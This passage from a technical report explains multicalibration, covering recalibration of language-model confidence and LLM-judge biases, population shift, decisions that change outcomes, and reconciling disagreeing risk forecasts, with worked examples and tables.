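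On another platform, the team ran randomised comparisons on live traffic for 27 tree ensembles that already used Platt scaling. The MCGrad version did significantly better than 24 of them and replaced them. Ranking also improved for 24 models. Exact figures are available for four, where ranking improved by 1, 6, 24 and 33 percent. Platt scaling can't improve ranking because it keeps cases in the same order.

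For the model with the 33 percent gain, squared error fell by only 0.45 percent. The outcome was probably rare, and squared error is small for rare outcomes however well or badly the model ranks cases.

These are stronger tests than the ones on public data, because the starting models were already tree ensembles. But the comparison was with Platt scaling, which can be a weak baseline. On US census data in *Measuring multi-calibration*, isotonic regression reduced multicalibration error by a fifth to a third, while Platt scaling made it more than eight times as large. Tax and colleagues also don't say which metric decided each live test, so the 24 wins don't show how much anyone saved by acting on the predictions.

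### Is this answer right? Confidence in language models

For a language model, the outcome is usually whether an answer is correct, and the prediction is the model's confidence in that answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident about logic puzzles from law-school admission tests but underconfident about easier science and reading questions.

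The researchers varied difficulty alone by asking the models to guess a person's age at death and say how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the correct age. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34 percent and the actual probability was 10 percent. For 20 years, the figures were 81 and 92 percent. Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel in the average. OpenAI's GPT-o3 had an average confidence of 54.1 percent and a success rate of 54.2 percent, yet it was still more overconfident on harder questions. A test on groups defined by difficulty would detect this pattern, which a single correction for the whole population would miss.

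Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, made such group corrections for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their starting score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They clustered the questions by meaning into 27 to 42 topic groups for each question set. They formed ten other groups by having a second language model read the first model's written reasoning and answer yes/no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered several answers.

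In one example, 87 answers about computer security had confidences between 70 and 80 percent after the correction for topics. Their average confidence was 76 percent and 75 percent were right, so the confidences looked well calibrated. But among the questions where several answers were plausible according to the reasoning, only half were answered correctly, compared with 91 percent of the rest.

The table shows squared error on held-out questions. The second row follows from the first, because assigning every answer a confidence equal to the accuracy $a$ gives a squared error of $a(1-a)$.

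| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 83% | 75% | 62% | 21% |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Original score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibrated for topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Multicalibrated for reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
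| Multicalibrated for both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The original score was worse than giving every answer the same confidence. Simple recalibration accounts for most of the total improvement, but on MMLU and MMLU-Pro the recalibrated score is barely better than a constant. Using the groups improves the score further because answers that had the same score can then get different confidences, which recalibration alone can't do.

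Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced squared error by 4.5 to 15 percent but did not consistently reduce calibration error within topics. On MMLU, the average squared calibration error in a topic was 0.008 with topics alone and 0.010 with both kinds of groups. So squared error fell because the predictor separated right answers from wrong ones better, rather than from better calibration within topics.

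The corrections need to be fitted on data similar to the data they will be used on. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted the topic correction on PopQA, where the model is usually wrong, and applied it to MMLU, squared error rose from 0.233 to 0.432. When they used both kinds of groups in the correction, it rose to 0.269.

A low squared error also doesn't ensure that confidence depends on the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated an estimator that bases its confidence on the difficulty of the question and ignores the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its squared error was 0.17, compared with a squared error of 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Yet it would give two answers to the same question the same confidence, so it couldn't help someone choose between them. In tests of ten real methods on 11 language models, most gave similar confidence when a prompt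 or an answer was reworded, but had trouble giving different confidence to answers with different meanings.

### Lower error and better decisions

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closer to measuring decisions. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and such judges can favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or one written by a related model. The outcome is whether a person preferred the first answer, and the groups are based on the order, relative length and origin of the two answers. The study applied MCGrad to the confidence of Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, on five data sets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons each.

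Without access to the groups, the correction reduced the median calibration error by 64 percent for order, 60 percent for length and 46 percent for origin. Giving it the groups usually reduced the errors further. Log loss fell by an average of 24 percent, and the judge's agreement with people rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. On the largest data set, agreement rose from 63 to 69 percent.

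The paper proves that such a correction improves the judge's choices if the groups include those defined by the original judge's two possible verdicts and the gain from switching answers exceeds the remaining calibration error. Suppose the original judge picked the second answer, and the corrected score gives the first a 70 percent chance of being the one people prefer. If the corrected scores are calibrated among the cases where the original judge picked the second answer, switching makes the choice right 70 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. In general, each switch raises expected accuracy by twice the distance between the new score and one half.

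The correction was fitted to people's verdicts, whereas the main rival methods swapped the answers' order or adjusted for length, so some of the gain in agreement may come from the extra human labels. Ordinary recalibration methods that also used human labels had higher calibration errors than the full correction in all 14 combinations of data set and bias.

Agreement with people, like the error rates in the early multiaccuracy experiments, measures decisions only at a threshold of one half. Three of the multicalibration studies described here report this kind of accuracy: the one on judges, the one by Hansen and colleagues, and *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). To inform users with other thresholds, a study would have to report the average loss at those thresholds before and after correction, and compare it with the loss from a blanket policy. None of the studies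 here tracked what people did with the corrected predictions and the losses that resulted.

None of these experiments directly compared calibrated multiaccuracy with full multicalibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, which corrected the confidence of four language models, comes closest. One of its methods only makes average confidence match accuracy within each group, which is multiaccuracy for those groups. That method had the highest accuracy, while a multicalibration method had the lowest squared error. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) also applied separate corrections for multiaccuracy and multicalibration, both with a tolerance of 0.01, but multiaccuracy alone does not guarantee calibration. The 2022 trial that alternated between multiaccuracy and calibration used artificial data and did not include a multicalibrated predictor for comparison. These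 experiments therefore do not test Gopalan and colleagues' guess that calibrated multiaccuracy could need 100 times less data in practice.

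## Limits: extra information, changed populations and single cases

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that users know nothing relevant beyond the forecast and the benchmark rules, that new cases come from the same population as the data, and that acting on a forecast does not change the outcome. They also concern averages over many cases, so they do not determine what risk to assign to one person.

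### Users who know more than the forecaster

A doctor who examines a patient may notice a symptom that the forecast does not use. In the table, a calibrated forecast is 0.4 for half the patients and 0.6 for the rest, and half the patients at each value have the symptom. The entries are the actual illness rates.

| | No symptom | Symptom | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
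| Forecast 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

At a treatment cost of 0.55, someone who trusts the forecast treats the patients with a forecast of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.475. Not treating the patients with the symptom and a forecast of 0.4 is a mistake, because their risk is 0.7. Treating only the two groups with a risk of 0.7 would reduce the average loss to 0.425.

The doctor may not be able to work out this rule, because doing so requires outcome records for each combination of forecast and symptom. The illness rate is 0.6 with the symptom and 0.4 without it, so the symptom and a high forecast both look like warning signs. But a doctor who treats only patients with both signs has an average loss of 0.5125, which is worse than treating nobody.

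Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that calibrated predictions may not be enough for someone with extra information to find the best policy. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who cites their result on a statistics blog, thinks the claim that calibration is enough for good decisions is close to a tautology, because it assumes that the user has only the forecast. If doctors had only the forecast, hospitals could automate their decisions. Hospitals keep doctors involved partly because they expect them to know more than the model, or to notice when its assumptions no longer hold. Hullman leaves open whether this expectation is justified.

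Hullman also points out that doctors may have to show that a particular decision was not negligent, and calibration is not evidence of that. In a later post, Hullman doubts that multicalibration is practical when there are very many features or possible diagnoses. Some medical researchers consider it utopian to aim for calibration at every combination of features, though multicalibration requires less.

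If the symptom is on record, the forecaster can add it to both the features and the tests. If the forecast is then exactly multicalibrated for patients with and without the symptom, the doctor gains nothing by also using the symptom. Calibrated multiaccuracy does not ensure this. In the example of groups G and H, knowing a patient's group still helped.

This reply doesn't cover information that nobody records, such as a doctor's impression from a conversation. A hospital could ask doctors to enter their own risk estimate before they see the forecast, then use that estimate as a feature. Finding out whether doctors decide better with the forecast requires a randomised trial. A reader of Hullman's first post cites a trial of a sepsis warning system that reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 hours.

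### When the population changes

Suppose a hospital fits a predictor to its own patients and a second hospital wants to use it. Let the *density ratio* $w(x)$ be how many times more common the features $x$ are at the second hospital than at the first. If people with the same features have the same risk at both, we can calculate averages at the second hospital by reweighting cases from the first:

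$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[g(x)\,(y-p(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,g(x)\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

With $g=1$, the right side is a multiaccuracy test. If $w$ never exceeds $W$, then $w/W$ lies between 0 and 1. If a predictor passes the test with $w/W$ at tolerance $\alpha$, its average forecast at the second hospital is wrong by at most $W\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.005$ and $W=4$, that is 2 percentage points.

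To be calibrated at the second hospital, the predictor must pass the test for every $g$ that is a function $h(p(x))$ of the prediction. On the old population, these tests use the products $w(x)\,h(p(x))$, so they are multicalibration tests. To do as well as the benchmark rules in the new population, the predictor must also pass the tests that use the products $w(x)\,\partial\ell(c(x))$.

The forecast for groups G and H was calibrated when the two groups were equally common, but it is no longer calibrated at a clinic where 80 percent of patients belong to H. The density ratio there is 1.6 in H and 0.4 in G. The average forecast is still right, because this ratio is a weighted sum of the two group tests. But the illness rate is now 0.36 among patients with a forecast of 0.3, and 0.64 among those with a forecast of 0.7. At a treatment cost of 0.35, acting on the forecast gives an average loss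 of 0.355, slightly worse than treating everyone.

In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues used the result for averages to estimate statistics in populations that the forecaster has not seen. The usual method, propensity weighting, estimates the density ratio separately for each new population and reweights the old outcomes. They instead fit one predictor that passes the tests for a whole class of possible ratios. Anyone can then average its forecasts over a new population, using only that population's features. They prove that this is nearly as accurate as propensity weighting if some ratio in the class is close to the true one. They call their condition multicalibration, but they define it as what this report calls multiaccuracy. *HappyMap* (2023) confirms that multiaccuracy is enough for averages, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) also covers the transfer of multicalibration.

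One experiment used an American health survey of 20,050 adults to estimate 15-year mortality in a second survey. Mortality was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second, largely because the samples differed in make-up. The table shows the size of the error in percentage points.

| Method | Everyone | White adults | Black adults | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average from the first survey | 10.10 | 18.55 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
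| Propensity weighting | 2.37 | 3.53 | 4.00 | 3.53 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Random forest, corrected on the first survey | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 2.19 |

The ordinary random forest accounts for most of the improvement over the first survey's average. The correction reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups the researchers examined, but increased it for the oldest group.

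The tests also have to suit the way the population changes. In a second experiment, on voting, the researchers exaggerated the differences between two survey samples. A predictor corrected with decision trees had low error when a tree described the difference between the populations, but considerable error when a logistic model described it.

Reweighting by features fails if the risk changes among people with the same features, for example when a new variant makes a virus more dangerous. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the tests to functions of both the features and the outcome. If these functions include the density ratios for all the populations of interest, relabelling the predictions can barely improve them in any of those populations.

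This condition can be impossible to meet. If everyone's risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 but their features don't change, the average forecast doesn't change either, so it can't match the outcome rate both before and after the rise. The forecaster then needs new outcome data. Until the data arrive, users can apply the worst-case rule to the risks they consider possible.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

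In the treatment example, $y$ is the harm that would occur without treatment, so it can't be observed in patients who are treated. Suppose 100 patients have a correct forecast of 0.3, and a clinic treats anyone whose forecast is above 0.25. All 100 are treated and none falls ill, so anyone who compares forecasts with outcomes will wrongly conclude that the forecast was 30 percentage points too high. If the clinic refits the predictor to these records, the new forecast will be 0. The next 100 similar patients will then go untreated, and about 30 of them will fall ill.

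Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, discuss the early warning systems that American schools use to find pupils who are unlikely to graduate. If the school helps these pupils and they graduate, the warnings look inaccurate. Kim and Perdomo's solution is to predict a separate probability $p(x,a)$ for each action $a$ that the school could take. The best response is then

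$$k_\ell(x)=\arg\min_a\big[\,p(x,a)\,\ell(1,a)+(1-p(x,a))\,\ell(0,a)\,\big].$$

When actions affect outcomes, the loss can reward accurate forecasts or good outcomes. For example, if $y=1$ means that a student graduates, a school that uses the loss $1-y$ chooses whichever action makes graduation most likely. A *performative omnipredictor* is an omnipredictor for this setting.

The proof is the earlier argument with simulated outcomes, except that we now draw them with probability $p(x,a)$ for the action taken. Average losses must again be nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes. For a benchmark rule $r$, this requires

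$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial\ell(r(x))\,\big(y-p(x,r(x))\big)\big]\approx 0,$$

where $y$ is the outcome after the action $r(x)$.

Checking this condition requires data on what happens under each action. Kim and Perdomo assume a trial that assigns actions uniformly at random. With $K$ actions, about one person in $K$ gets the action a given rule would have chosen, and these people are a random sample of the population. One trial can therefore test every rule without any of them being put into practice. The number of cases needed grows polynomially with $K$ and only logarithmically with the numbers of rules and losses. But the computation grows in proportion to the number of losses, and the learner must have the list of losses in advance.

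Kim and Perdomo give an example that we can read as two types of pupil and two support programmes. Suppose 80 percent of pupils graduate if the programme suits their type and 20 percent if it doesn't. In a randomised trial, neither the type nor the programme on its own correlates with graduation, so a logistic regression on the two predicts 50 percent for every combination and can't help anyone choose a programme. But under the rule that matches programmes to types, 80 percent graduate rather than the predicted 50 percent, so the predictor fails the test for that rule. Correcting it for this rule and for the opposite one recovers the true probabilities.

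Many schools and hospitals could not justify assigning help at random, and Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn such predictors from ordinary records. Their model also assumes that decisions don't change people's features, which rules out cases where applicants alter their behaviour to get a better score. It assumes that each outcome depends only on that person's own features and action, so it doesn't fit a vaccine that also protects the neighbours. It can handle population changes unrelated to the forecasts if the forecaster multiplies the losses by the possible density ratios.

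### Two forecasts for one person

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent because she carried a faulty gene. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) uses this case to ask what such a number means. The 87 percent presumably came from the cancer rate among women with the same mutation, and a group that also matched her age or habits would have given a different number. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the group the *reference class problem*.

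Another of Dawid's examples is a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his risk of failing is how often he fails other exams, and another is how often other students fail statistics. Adding more and more information might make the estimates settle on one "deep" risk, but Dawid sees no clear reason why it should. Such a risk would also be hard to check, because the group that matches Karl eventually contains only Karl.

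Dawid instead starts with individual forecasts and checks them against group frequencies, as tests on the residual do. In an infinite sequence of cases, sufficiently demanding tests determine the forecasts almost uniquely. But those forecasts depend on what information the forecaster has, and usually no computer could calculate them. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on a choice of which details to use and how to turn them into a number. In Höltgen's view, calibration on the sets of cases that matter to the user makes these numbers useful.

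Two good predictors can disagree about one patient when each uses only some of the patient's features. Suppose that, in the four-type population, one clinic records only the first feature and another records only the second. Both clinics' forecasts are calibrated and have the same squared error.

| | Type 00 | Type 01 | Type 10 | Type 11 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the first feature | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.2188 |
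| Forecast from the second feature | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.2188 |
| Both forecasts after reconciliation | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.1406 |
| True risks | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |

At a treatment cost of 0.4, the second clinic would treat a patient of type 00 and the first would not. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that the clinics can use such disagreements to improve both forecasts. The clinics take the patients for whom one forecast is higher than the other by more than $\varepsilon$, and measure how many fall ill. The two average forecasts for this group differ, so at least one must be wrong. The clinics correct the worse one by adding the same amount to all its predictions in the group, then repeat the process.

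In the example, patients of types 00 and 11 never fall ill, so both clinics lower their forecasts for those types to 0. After four corrections, the two clinics' forecasts are identical.

**Why the process ends.** Suppose the forecasts differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for a share $\alpha$ of the population. In at least half of these cases, the same forecast is the higher one. The two averages over those cases differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so one of them is at least $\varepsilon/2$ from the actual rate. Correcting it reduces that forecast's squared error by at least

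$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2=\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

So the corrections are guaranteed to end, as with the earlier learning algorithms. They require on the order of $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, however complex the two predictors are. For $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 100,000 cases, compared with 1,000 for estimating the illness rate in a single group that makes up a tenth of the population.

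When researchers restrict models to one class, such as linear rules, they often find equally accurate models that disagree. Roth and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a corrected model leave its original class. They also extend the method to long series of challenges, in which anyone can point to a group where a model seems wrong. One fixed data set is enough to settle a number of challenges exponential in the size of the data set.

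Roth and colleagues emphasise that the process guarantees agreement but not truth. In the example, reconciliation leaves both clinics predicting half the true risk for types 01 and 10, so they are no longer calibrated, and their disagreements don't reveal the error. Recalibrating would recover the true risks in this population, but in general, outcomes alone can't determine individual probabilities. A world where every day has a 50 percent chance of rain produces the same kind of record as one where a random half of the days were certain to be rainy from the start.

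Models that agree for 99 percent of people may be little comfort to a patient for whom they still disagree. Roth and colleagues reply that because such patients are few, a hospital can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. They also address the objection that a model uses only a record of a person and misses what makes them unique, saying that one can add the missing detail to the record. The amount of data needed for agreement doesn't grow with the level of detail, but somebody has to record the detail first, as with the doctor's private information.

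*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2025) shows that forecasts reconciled to agree with each other can lead to worse decisions than the originals. In a version of its example, there are two equally common types of patient, one that never falls ill and one that always does.

| | First type | Second type | Squared error | Wrong decisions at $c=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
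| Forecast A | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.3125 | Half |
| Forecast B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3025 | All |

B is 0.1 higher than A for everyone and has the correct average, so reconciliation raises A until it equals B. A's squared error falls, but every decision based on A is now wrong.

Du and colleagues' algorithm finds people for whom the two forecasts lead to different actions. It corrects the forecast that gets the difference in loss between those actions wrong, then makes that forecast decision calibrated among these people. In the example, A and B lead to different actions only for the first type. The algorithm lowers B's forecast for that type to 0, so both forecasts then lead to the right decision for it. The second type still goes untreated under both forecasts, so the algorithm makes no correction there.

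Du and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of losses, the process lowers the squared error of every forecast it corrects and leaves few conflicts over actions. It may raise a user's average loss, but the forecaster can make that increase as small as desired. In experiments on two image classifiers, it reduced average decision loss more than reconciling the forecasts alone did, and the results were similar for photographs of skin lesions. The image experiment drew its losses at random, so it doesn't show how much the process would help with the losses real users face.
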